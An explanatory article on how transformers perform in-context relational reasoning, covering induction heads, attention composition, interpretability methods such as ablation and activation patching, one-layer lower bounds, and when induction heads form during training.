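# How transformers reason about relations in their context: induction heads and the circuits that extend them

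## What is in-context relational reasoning, and which parts of a transformer could do it?

In-context relational reasoning is a language model's ability to answer a question from how items in its prompt relate to one another. For example, the answer to the prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" is Ann, and the model can't get this from anything it learned beforehand about people called Ann. Both names and both foods appear in the prompt, so the answer depends on how they are paired. Swapping "jam" and "pie" in the first sentence changes the answer to Pete, although the prompt still contains the same words. A relational query is a question like this one, whose answer depends on how two or more items in the prompt are related and not on any single item.

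Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Research on how transformers answer relational queries is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

"Who wrote *Hamlet*?" also concerns a relation, but a model can answer it from its weights, the numbers set during training. A relational query instead requires in-context learning, which means using information in the prompt to improve predictions without changing the weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a general rule from a memorised table of word sequences. A rule that continues "A B … A" with "B" works whatever A and B are, while a table covers only the sequences in it.

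In ordinary text, a phrase may both occur earlier in the document and be one the model memorised in training, so an answer could come from either source. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two sources to count how often real text calls for recall from context. They picked out pairs of adjacent tokens that had already appeared in the same document, then discarded any pair that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, such as "of the". About 6.4% of tokens in their text collection remained. The filter is rough because it misses paraphrases and a model may have memorised rare phrases too. Experiments with made-up pairings, such as those with Pete and Ann, largely avoid confusing recall from context with memorisation.

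### Associative recall

The simplest task of this family is associative recall. The model receives a series of key-value pairs, then one of the keys, and must return that key's value. In an example from *Tasklets* (2026), a set of small tests for language-model designs, the context pairs 4 with 7, 3 with 8 and 2 with 6, so when 4 comes up again, the right output is 7. The full test has 128 tokens of context followed by 32 queries. A noisier version puts irrelevant tokens between the pairs and between a key and its value. This is closer to prose, where a word like "loves" stands between "Ann" and "pie".

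The running example is associative recall with "pie" as the key and "Ann" as the value, except that the value comes before the key. If the question were "What does Ann love?", the key would come first, as usual. The order matters because the induction head, the first circuit in the next section, copies what *followed* an earlier match.

Arora and colleagues trace work on associative recall in machine learning back to 1969. They compared attention, the component that lets a transformer look back over its text, with gated convolutions, which combine positions through filters that stay the same for every input. Recall from context accounted for 82% of the average difference in prediction quality between the two. On the tokens that needed recall, a transformer with 70 million parameters did better than a convolutional model with 1.4 billion (perplexity 2.41 against 3.43, where lower is better).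 They argue that attention does better because it computes where to look from the input, and the distance back to the right item changes from text to text. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) likewise found that standard attention solved every setting in controlled tests with up to 64 pairs. These results make attention the obvious place to look for relational reasoning, but they compare whole designs, so they don't show how a trained transformer finds its answer.

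### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a vector, a list of numbers. From then on it keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (a small feed-forward network), and each part adds its output to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

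$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer writes to it stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

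An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at others by taking dot products, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that sum to one. In matrix form, with all queries, keys and values stacked up, the standard formula is

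$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. Suppose three positions get scaled scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total, so the best match takes about 94% of the weight and the other two share the rest. The head then adds up the values in these proportions, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$ and writes it into the residual stream at position $i$. *Compositional Attention* (2021) describes the two halves as search and retrieval. Queries and keys settle where a head reads; the value and output matrices settle what it copies from there. Together they make a match-and-copy operation, which is the basic move in associative recall.

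Language models use causal attention, which means that $A_{ij}$, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, is 0 whenever $j > i$. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) describes this condition as a causal mask. The mask keeps a model from attending to the token it is learning to predict.

An MLP layer computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, at each position separately. It can transform what a position already holds, but it cannot use information from another position. The embedding, the rescaling and the unembedding also work position by position, so attention is the only component that moves information between positions. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, tested a tiny model with no attention layer on a symbolic version of sentences like "When John and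 Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is the name that occurs only once. The model gave each of the six names in its vocabulary the same probability, about 16.7%.

"Pie" comes after "Ann", and every layer has the same mask, so no vector in any layer at the position of "Ann" can record that Ann loves pie, though the vector at "pie" can record it. The vectors in the first sentence also can't depend on the question, because it comes later. So the model either links names and foods in advance, in a form that serves whatever question follows, or makes the link at the positions of the question by attending to the first sentence.

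### How heads work together

A single look back is rarely enough. Elhage and colleagues showed that in a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, each head amounts to a set of rules in which an earlier token and the current token together raise the chance of certain next tokens. More layers add something new only when heads compose, meaning that one head's output becomes part of the input to a later head. A later head has three input matrices, and so there are three ways to compose, which *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines by the matrix that reads the earlier head's output:

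- Query composition: the later head's query matrix reads it, which changes what the later head looks for.
- Key composition: the later head's key matrix reads it, which changes which queries a position matches.
- Value composition: the later head's value matrix reads it, which changes what information the later head copies.

Suppose an early head copies "Ann" onto the position of the first "pie". If the question is "What does Ann love?", a later head can search for "Ann", match the copy at that position and bring back "pie". That is key composition. If the question is "Who loves pie?", a later head can search for "pie" and bring back the copied "Ann", which is value composition. In both cases the search starts at the question mark, whose own vector initially holds nothing about Ann or pie, so another early head must first carry the word there from the question. That is query composition.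 (The "pie" inside the question would match the search too, so a working circuit needs some way to set it aside.)

This sketch shows what the parts permit, but researchers have also found each ingredient in trained models. In this literature, a circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given computation. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes a chain in the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, uses to handle the sentence about John and Mary. A head in layer 3 attends from the second "John" to the first. Its output feeds into the values of a head in layer 7, and heads like that one then change the queries of later copying heads so that they avoid "John".

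Elhage and colleagues stress that value composition differs from query and key composition. In value composition, one head copies what another has already copied, so the pair behaves like a single "virtual" head with a longer reach. Query and key composition change where a head attends, which no single head can reproduce. Virtual heads played little part in the small two-layer models they studied.

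### What the tests can and cannot show

An attention pattern is the grid of weights $A_{ij}$ for a given prompt. If a head at the question mark puts nearly all its weight on "Ann", it reads from that position. The pattern doesn't show what information the head copies, since by the middle layers the vector at "Ann" also holds traces of other tokens. Nor does it show whether anything later in the model uses the copy, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance.

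A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, such as who loves pie from the vector at "pie". High accuracy means the information is present in an easily readable form, but the model may never use it. To check whether the probe could fit any labels equally well, researchers can retrain it on random labels and compare the two accuracies. Low accuracy proves little, because the model may encode the property in a form the probe cannot read.

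The logit lens requires no training. It applies the model's own unembedding to a vector from a middle layer, as though the remaining layers added nothing, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used it on short family stories. For example, if John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, then Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". In all the pretrained models they tried, words for family relations dominated the readout from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The method assumes that middle layers already use the same format as the last one, so a meaningless readout may only mean that the format differs. A correct readout also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On stories with ten links, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy at intermediate layers but 10% at the output, which Curth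 and colleagues attribute partly to a prompt format the model was not trained to expect.

Unlike those three methods, which only observe the model, ablation intervenes on it. Researchers set a component's output to zero or replace it with an average, then measure how much the model's performance drops. If $M$ is a score such as accuracy, Barez and colleagues define the necessity of a component as $1 - M_{\text{ablated}}/M_{\text{intact}}$, so a drop from 90% to 45% gives 0.5. A large drop may come from general damage, so they recommend also ablating random components of the same size and testing unrelated behaviours. The component may still contribute to the behaviour even if the drop is small, since another one may do the same job.

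Activation patching moves an internal vector from one run into another. Run the model on the original prompt (answer: Ann) and on a version with the foods exchanged (answer: Pete). Then repeat the second run, but overwrite one vector with its counterpart from the first. If the prediction flips to Ann, that vector carried what distinguished the two prompts. Curth and colleagues score the result as

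$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{changed}}}$$

with negative values set to zero, where $D$ is the logit of the original prediction minus the logit of the new one. A score of 1 at the final position in a middle layer means that everything relevant has already arrived there. A high score at the altered word means that its information has not yet moved on, or that the final position fetches it directly. Because of the causal mask, a patch never affects earlier positions. The score makes sense only if the alteration changes the model's prediction in the first place, so Curth and colleagues kept only stories where it did, whether or not the predictions were right. Patching therefore traces what drives a prediction, and the prediction may be wrong.

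### Necessary, sufficient, and in which model

Ablation mainly provides evidence that a component is necessary. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers leave it intact, replace all activations outside it with those from an altered prompt, and check whether the behaviour remains. A head that carries "pie" to the question mark may be necessary but unable to produce "Ann" by itself. If either of two heads can supply "Ann", each may be sufficient without being necessary. Sufficiency can also be trivial. Patching the final vector in the last layer always restores the original prediction, but doesn't show how the model computed it. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

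The choice of model matters as much as the choice of test. Adhikari found that one attention layer with two heads and no MLPs was enough for perfect accuracy on the symbolic name task, while a model with one head could only split its probability between the two names in the prompt. Researchers can inspect almost every weight in a network that small. But each training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so the perfect score doesn't measure performance on unseen sequences. GPT-2 small also solves the natural-language version with a much longer chain of heads. Adhikari suggests that circuits in broadly trained models may be more elaborate because the same parts must serve many tasks. The small circuit therefore shows one way a transformer can do the task, but a pretrained model may do it differently.

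Extra training on a task can also change what the tests find. Curth and colleagues saw only limited signs that pretrained models use more of their layers for longer chains of family relations in stories. The signs were clearer after they trained models further on the stories, and clearest when that training did nothing to preserve general language ability. Olsson and colleagues similarly grade their evidence by model, calling it causal for small attention-only transformers and mostly correlational for large ones.

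## How does an induction head find and copy the right token?

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If token B once followed token A, and A has just appeared again, the head raises the score of B. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, and the two form the induction circuit.

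The circuit needs two heads because it has to search for A but copy B. Before the first attention layer, the vector at B's position encodes only B and perhaps its place in the sequence. A search for A would therefore find the earlier A, and copying from there would only repeat A.

### Two heads in two layers

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it, whatever the tokens are, and copies that previous token into the current position. When B follows A, B's position then holds both B and a record that A came before it.

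In the second layer, the induction head makes its query from the current token and its keys from these records. At the second A, the query fits the key at B's position. The head then copies the token B from that position, leaves the record behind, and raises the logit of B as the next token. This is key composition. If $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $W$ is a matrix that scores identical tokens highly, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

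$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W x_{j-1}$$

The index $j-1$ is the important part: the head compares the current token with the predecessor of each candidate.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the circuit into five steps: attending to the previous token, copying it, reading from the right parts of the residual stream, matching, and copying the result. In the third step, the induction head must take its query from the current token, its key from the previous-token head's output, and its value from the token at the attended position. If it also took its key from the token at that position, it would attend to the earlier A instead of the token after it.

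### The sequence A B C A

One-hot vectors, which have a 1 in one slot and 0 everywhere else, make the arithmetic easy to follow. Let A be (1,0,0), B be (0,1,0) and C be (0,0,1). Each position also has a second block of three slots for its predecessor. After the first layer, position 2 holds (0,1,0 | 1,0,0), which means that its token is B and the previous token is A. Position 3 holds (0,0,1 | 0,1,0), and position 4 holds (1,0,0 | 0,0,1). Position 1 has no predecessor, so its second block stays all zeros.

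The induction head at position 4 compares that position's first block, (1,0,0), with the second block at every position. Only position 2 matches. If a match scores $\beta$ and every other position scores 0, the weight on B is $e^\beta/(e^\beta+3)$.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Recorded predecessor | none | A | B | C |
| Weight if a match scores 4 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
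| Weight if a match scores 1 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The output is the sum of the tokens, weighted by these proportions. With a match score of 4, the weights are about 0.03 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.02 for C. With a score of 1, B still has the largest weight, 0.48, but A gets 0.35 because it occupies two positions.

The longer the text, the higher the matching token must score to receive most of the attention weight. Among 1,000 positions with a single match, a score of 4 puts only about 5% of the weight on the right token, and reaching 95% requires a score of nearly 10. A model can produce higher scores by scaling up the values in the matrices that compute them.

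The empty record at position 1 is a simplification. The causal mask lets the first position attend only to itself, so a real previous-token head would record A as its own predecessor there and create a false match. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) use a similar construction in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* and block the earliest positions from the search.

### How real vectors keep the two roles apart

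Real transformers don't have a separate block for the predecessor. The previous-token head adds its output to the same vector that already holds the current token, so "A is here" and "A came before" must look different within one sum. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, wrote down weights that achieve this:

$$W_K^1=\sum_t p_t\,p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W_K^2=\sum_k w_E(k)\,\big(W_O^1W_V^1\,w_E(k)\big)^\top$$

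Here $p_t$ is the vector for position $t$ and $w_E(k)$ is the vector for token $k$. The query matrices are fixed to the identity, so each $W_K$ alone determines which queries match which keys. $W_K^1$ matches every position with the one before it. $W_K^2$ matches every token with the altered copy of itself that the previous-token head writes. The head makes this copy by multiplying the token's vector by $W_O^1W_V^1$, which turns it in a new direction. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular (in 128 dimensions their dot product is typically around 0.09), so the copy hardly interferes with the original.

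$W_K^2$ is a sum over particular tokens, and the circuit matches only those tokens. Bietti and colleagues saw this effect when they trained models on sequences of 256 characters generated from the letter statistics of Shakespeare. Within each sequence, each of a few "trigger" characters always had the same successor, but that successor changed from one sequence to the next. When the triggers were the same characters throughout training, the induction head responded only to them, but when the triggers varied, it responded to any repeated character. The circuit can therefore apply the rule "A B … A, therefore B" to any B, but it applies the rule to any A only if it has learned to do so in training.

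### Finding the circuit in a trained model

Elhage and colleagues tested their account on a string of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics don't help predict such a string, but the induction heads attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. When there is no match, an induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing. Raw attention weights can be misleading in such cases, so Elhage and colleagues also scaled each weight by the size of the value vector the head copies.

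Elhage and colleagues then looked for the mechanism in the weights. Multiplying the matrices along a path gives a table of how strongly each token matches, or promotes, every other token. If a head matches or copies tokens, each token in the table should mainly select itself. They tested for this with eigenvalues, whose sum equals the sum of the table's diagonal. In the induction heads, the eigenvalues were strongly positive for both matching and copying. They call this strong evidence, not proof, because some tokens can still lower their own scores even when all the eigenvalues are positive.

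The first version of the analysis showed the induction heads composing with only a single previous-token head, because a programming error had filtered out other connections. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also compose with a head that attends to the last several tokens, which would let them match on more than one preceding token.

### A second way to reach the same token

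Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the scores of the tokens it attends to (copying). They chose a behavioural definition because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLPs. Heads with different internal mechanisms can therefore meet the definition.

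In GPT-2 they saw evidence of a different circuit, which they call pointer arithmetic. In the sequence A B C A, an early head at position 4 finds the earlier A and copies its position, 1. The induction head adds one to that and attends to position 2, where B is. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares the two circuits and calls the early head a duplicate-token head. The two heads work together by query composition. They need position vectors in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has but the models Olsson and colleagues trained do not.

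The difference matters for relational queries because it determines when the model links two items. A previous-token head links B to A as soon as B appears, whereas in pointer arithmetic the model starts searching for the earlier A only when A appears again.

A third arrangement appears in masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. A hidden position has no current token to search with. According to *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), an early head copies a neighbouring token into the hidden position to form the query, and the same head supplies the matching record at the source. Some induction heads in these models match on the previous token and others on the next. Copying was less exact than in the one-hot example. One induction head gave the copied token the highest score for only about one in five tokens in the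 vocabulary.

### Why one layer is not enough

The right continuation is B for the sequence A B D C A and C for the sequence D B A C A. In both, B is at position 2, C is at position 4 and the final A is at position 5. In a single attention layer, keys and queries depend only on a token and its position, so B's key, C's key and the final A's query are each the same in both sequences. The ratio between the head's attention to B and its attention to C is therefore also the same, although the right continuation differs.

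Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by letting each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. This gives B's position a key that contains A, without a second layer. One-layer models with this change became markedly better at using their context, while ordinary one-layer models did not.

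Still, one layer isn't strictly incapable. In the two sequences above, A and D have swapped places, and a large enough set of heads could encode the whole arrangement for a later step to decode. So the question is how large the layer must be. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can solve the task on sequences of length $n$ only if

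$$h \cdot m \cdot p = \Omega(n)$$

where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the length of the vectors and $p$ the number of bits of precision. The symbol $\Omega(n)$ means that the product must grow at least in proportion to $n$. With two layers, a constant number of heads, vectors of constant length and a precision that grows with $\log n$ are enough, provided there are no more distinct tokens than positions.

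The proof uses the transformer to construct a message between two people. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, such as 1, 0, 1, 1. Bob has a position in the list, such as 3, and must learn the bit there from a single message Alice sends. She doesn't know his position, so she must send at least $k$ bits. Their inputs can be combined into one sequence, with a 0 before each of Alice's bits, except for a "?" before the one Bob wants, and another "?" at the end: 0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?. A transformer that solves the induction task must output 1 for this sequence, which is the bit Bob needs.

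In a one-layer transformer, the keys and values at Alice's bits depend only on those bits and their positions, and the last query always comes from "?", so Alice can compute her share of the attention sum without Bob. For each head, she sends him the weighted average of her values and the total of her weights, which takes on the order of $m \cdot p$ bits. Bob adds his own share and gets the answer. $h \cdot m \cdot p$ therefore cannot be much smaller than $k$, because Alice would then have sent fewer bits than the minimum. The argument fails with a second layer, because a previous-token head mixes Bob's "?" into the vector at Alice's bit before the second layer computes attention.

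The theorem allows any position encoding and any function at each position before and after attention, so even an enormous MLP at the end wouldn't help. It assumes that rounding the model's internal numbers to $p$ bits leaves its outputs unchanged. Without a limit on precision, a single number could encode Alice's whole list. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) uses a different method to prove a limit for one layer without this assumption, but for the task of looking up a value in a table and then looking up the result in the same table.

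Other papers study how large a transformer must be for lookup tasks closer to relational queries. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) shows that one layer can look up entries whose key and value are next to each other, but that its size must grow in proportion to $N \log N$ for a vocabulary of $N$ tokens. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) applies the argument with Alice and Bob to a list of links between nodes, and shows that the same product of heads, vector length and precision must grow with the number of links, even when the queried node has only one outgoing link.

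These bounds describe how a layer's required size grows with sequence length, but they don't settle whether one layer is enough at ordinary lengths. For a layer with 12 heads, vectors of length 768 and 16-bit numbers, the product of these three values is about 147,000, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out success on a thousand tokens. Trained models show a gap at much shorter lengths. In the experiment by Bietti and colleagues, two-layer models correctly predicted over 99% of the repeated successors with fixed triggers and 95% with varying ones, compared with about 55% for one-layer models.

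### When earlier matches disagree

In real text, the same token often has different successors. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that their models became worse at predicting this "Potter" during the phase of training when induction heads formed, because the models now predicted another "Dursley".

When the current token has appeared more than once before, Sanford and colleagues define the right answer as the token after the most recent match. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that the task has several versions, each with a slightly different solution. The basic circuit gives every match the same score, so it averages over the tokens that followed them. If B followed A twice and C followed A once, sharp attention gives B two-thirds of the weight and C one-third. A bigram model estimates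 the next token in the same way, by counting which tokens followed the current one.

A longer match can settle some of these disagreements. Take the prompt "Pete loves jam. Tom loves jam. Sue loves jam. Joe loves jam. Ann loves pie. Ann loves". Matching on "loves" alone favours jam by four to one, but only "pie" followed "Ann loves". (The question "What does Ann love?" doesn't end with this phrase, so literal matching of this kind wouldn't answer it.)

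D'Angelo and colleagues worked out what an induction circuit computes when it matches on the last $k$ tokens. In their construction, $k$ first-layer heads record the $k$ tokens before each position. One second-layer head then adds $\beta$ to a position's score for each recorded token that agrees with the current context. If $o_j$ is the number of agreements at position $j$, the probability of token $m$ is

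$$P(m)=\frac{\sum_{j:\,x_j=m} e^{\beta o_j}}{\sum_j e^{\beta o_j}}$$

In the prompt about Ann, with each word and full stop as one token and $k=2$, "pie" has two agreements, each "jam" has one, and the other 15 positions searched have none. With $\beta=4$, "pie" gets 93% of the probability and "jam" 7%. With $\beta=1$, "jam" gets 33%, "pie" gets 22%, and the rest goes to names, full stops and "loves".

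D'Angelo and colleagues show that this formula is a mixture of n-gram estimates, which predict the next token by counting what followed contexts of a given length. Write $\gamma=e^\beta-1$, and let $K_i$ be the number of matches on $i$ context tokens, added up over every choice of $i$ places in the context. The estimate of order $i$ gets a share of

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\gamma^i K_i}{\sum_{r=0}^{k}\gamma^r K_r}$$

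For Ann's prompt, the two-token estimate has a share of 89% with $\beta=4$ and 9% with $\beta=1$. Older language models used similar mixtures, usually with fixed shares, but here the shares depend on the text. If "Ann loves" had never occurred before, $K_2$ would be zero and the shorter matches would determine the prediction without any extra rule. The circuit can also match on tokens that aren't adjacent, such as the word two places back but not the one in between.

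Softer attention is a disadvantage in Ann's case, where one sentence determines the answer, but it helps when the next token is partly random and a single observation is weak evidence. If a context had occurred only once, counting exact matches would assign 100% probability to the token that followed it and 0% to every other token.

A start token offers another remedy. Suppose the second-layer head always gives it a score of $\kappa$, and its value is spread evenly over the vocabulary. It then adds $e^\kappa/|V|$ to the numerator for each token, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $e^\kappa$ to the denominator. With very sharp attention and a suitable $\kappa$, the prediction becomes

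$$P(m)=\frac{N(m)+\alpha}{N+\alpha|V|}$$

where $N$ is the number of exact matches and $N(m)$ is how many of them $m$ followed. The constant $\alpha$ is a pseudo-count, as though the model had already seen every successor $\alpha$ times. With five possible tokens, $\alpha=1$ and one match followed by B, B gets 2/6 and the others 1/6 each. As matches accumulate, the start token matters less. Elhage and colleagues saw heads rest on the start token only when they found no match, but in this construction it always takes some of the weight.

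D'Angelo and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on random sequences in which each token depended on the two before it, with a vocabulary of five. Models without a start token spread attention over partial matches, while models with one used it as the formula predicts. Both came close to the best possible predictor. When contexts that shared their last token also tended to share successors, the models used partial matches even with a start token, and gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than on the older one. A version of the construction with only two trainable numbers did as well as fully trained models, including a standard transformer with MLPs. These experiments don't show that a model would learn the start token's even value, because it was set by hand.

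### Heads that prefer different successors

The construction treats two equally good matches alike, wherever they are, but not all heads in a broadly trained model do. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied induction heads in layer 15 of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. One head attended mostly to the successor in the latest repetition, another favoured the first repetition, and a third divided its attention about equally among all repetitions. A fourth also spread its attention over all repetitions, but included the tokens around each successor.

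A head could acquire such a preference if position added a little to the match score. If two matches score 4 and 5, for example, softmax splits the weight between them 27% to 73%. Saanum and Schulz did not trace the mechanism, though. They report attention patterns without ablations, so it is unclear how much each head's preference affects the model's predictions.

They also scrambled the words in the third repetition. Two of the heads, the one that had attended equally to all repetitions and the one that had included surrounding tokens, then barely attended to it. This would happen if the heads matched on several preceding tokens, because scrambling changed which tokens came before each word.

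In a harder test, the prompt contained three different scrambles of the phrase, each repeated three times in mixed order. Most of the heads came to prefer successors from earlier copies of the same scramble. One of them spread its attention evenly during the first three blocks and became selective only afterwards, which Saanum and Schulz interpret as learning within the prompt, perhaps driven by prediction errors. A simpler possible explanation is that the head matches longer contexts. Such a head would also look unselective at first, because in an order such as A, B, A, C, B, C, A, B, C (their example), only one of the first three blocks has an earlier copy to prefer.

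## When do induction heads form, and how much in-context learning do they explain?

Induction heads form early in training and quite suddenly. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and saw this at every model size, in models with more than one layer. As the heads formed, the models also became much better at using their context. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning, even in large models. Later experiments support or contradict this, depending on what they count as in-context learning.

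### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning using the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token. Tokens are usually easier to predict when more of the preceding text is available, so they compared the average loss at the 50th token of a text with the average loss at the 500th. They chose these positions somewhat arbitrarily and report that other positions lead to the same conclusions.

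Early in training, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) lower than at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap grew to roughly 0.4 nats, so the model gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. For large models, this window covers only 1–2% of training. The gap then stayed at about 0.4 nats until training ended, and it was about the same in small and large models. Large models may still use context better than small ones, because they also predict the 50th token better and a good prediction is harder to improve.

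In the same window, some attention heads began to score highly on prefix matching, the test with repeated random tokens. The overall loss curve also had a bump there. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never learned much from context.

Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change. They checked that it didn't coincide with a planned change in the training settings, and they saw it again when they trained some small models on other data. Apart from that experiment, all the models were trained on the same tokens in the same order, so the shared timing is weaker evidence than it seems.

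The experiment that let each head mix neighbouring keys is a stronger test. The change helped one-layer models and made in-context learning appear earlier in deeper ones. This suggests that matching on the previous token is enough to produce the improvement, but larger models may also use other mechanisms.

The best evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from ablation. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, while removing most other heads increased it, as measured by the gap in loss between early and late tokens. The paper's proposed explanation is that some tokens can be predicted both from ordinary word statistics and from the context. If an ablation makes the model worse at using word statistics, the context can improve its predictions more, so the gap grows.

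They did not run ablations on their full-scale models, because larger models have more heads to test and each test costs more. Olsson and colleagues grade their evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
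| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also argues that its case for induction heads as the main source of in-context learning is stronger at the phase change than at the end of training, because the gap of 0.4 nats could stay constant while the mechanism behind it changes.

### What sets the timing

The figure of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens applies to one way of training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters with different settings and also examined saved versions of Pythia, a family of open models, with up to 7 billion. Two settings predicted when induction heads formed: the batch size $B$, which is the number of sequences the model reads before each update of its weights,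 and the context length $C$. The number of updates before the heads form is approximately

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $T$ is a constant of about 570,000. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the context length reduces the number of updates to about 1,800 but raises the number of tokens to 60 million. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

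The training text must also make copying useful for prediction. In the 50-million-parameter models, no induction heads formed when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, probably because short contexts contain few repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues then generated text from natural word-pair statistics and varied two properties in the second half of each sequence. Frequency is the share of tokens that complete "A B … A", and reliability is how often B follows this second A. Induction heads formed when the frequency was 10% and the reliability 30%, but not when the frequency was 30% and the reliability 10%. In both cases 3% of tokens complete a repeated pair, so the number of repeated pairs doesn't by itself determine whether induction heads form. A model that copies after every repeated A would be right 30% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second.

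### Three numbers that make an induction head

These experiments show when the head forms, but not how its parts develop during training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains this for a simplified transformer. The model reads $N$ pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items, and must return that item's label. It has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs, and it puts each layer's output in separate slots instead of adding it to the existing vector.

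If each item is a vector of length $D$, this model has $28D^2$ weights, or about 115,000 for $D=64$. Muşat and colleagues proved that 19 numbers are enough to describe all of them throughout training. The proof uses symmetry. Items are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating or reflecting all of them leaves the data statistically unchanged. The average gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, must have the same symmetry. A square matrix with this symmetry can only multiply all vectors by the same number, so each block of weights that compares items with items reduces to a single number. Similar arguments reduce the other blocks, leaving 3 numbers for the first layer, 12 for the second and 4 for the output.

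In their experiments, only 3 of the 19 became large, and these make up an induction head:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label that holds a record of the same item.
- $\gamma$ makes the model output the label it has retrieved.

When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 at zero, the head formed slightly sooner. The rest of the model was evidently not helping.

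They also proved that the three numbers grow in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$, the reverse of the order in which the model uses them. At first, attention is uniform and the second layer returns an average of the whole context. The right label is a small part of this average, so outputting the average helps slightly. This benefit is proportional to $1/N$, so $\gamma$ takes time proportional to $N$ to grow.

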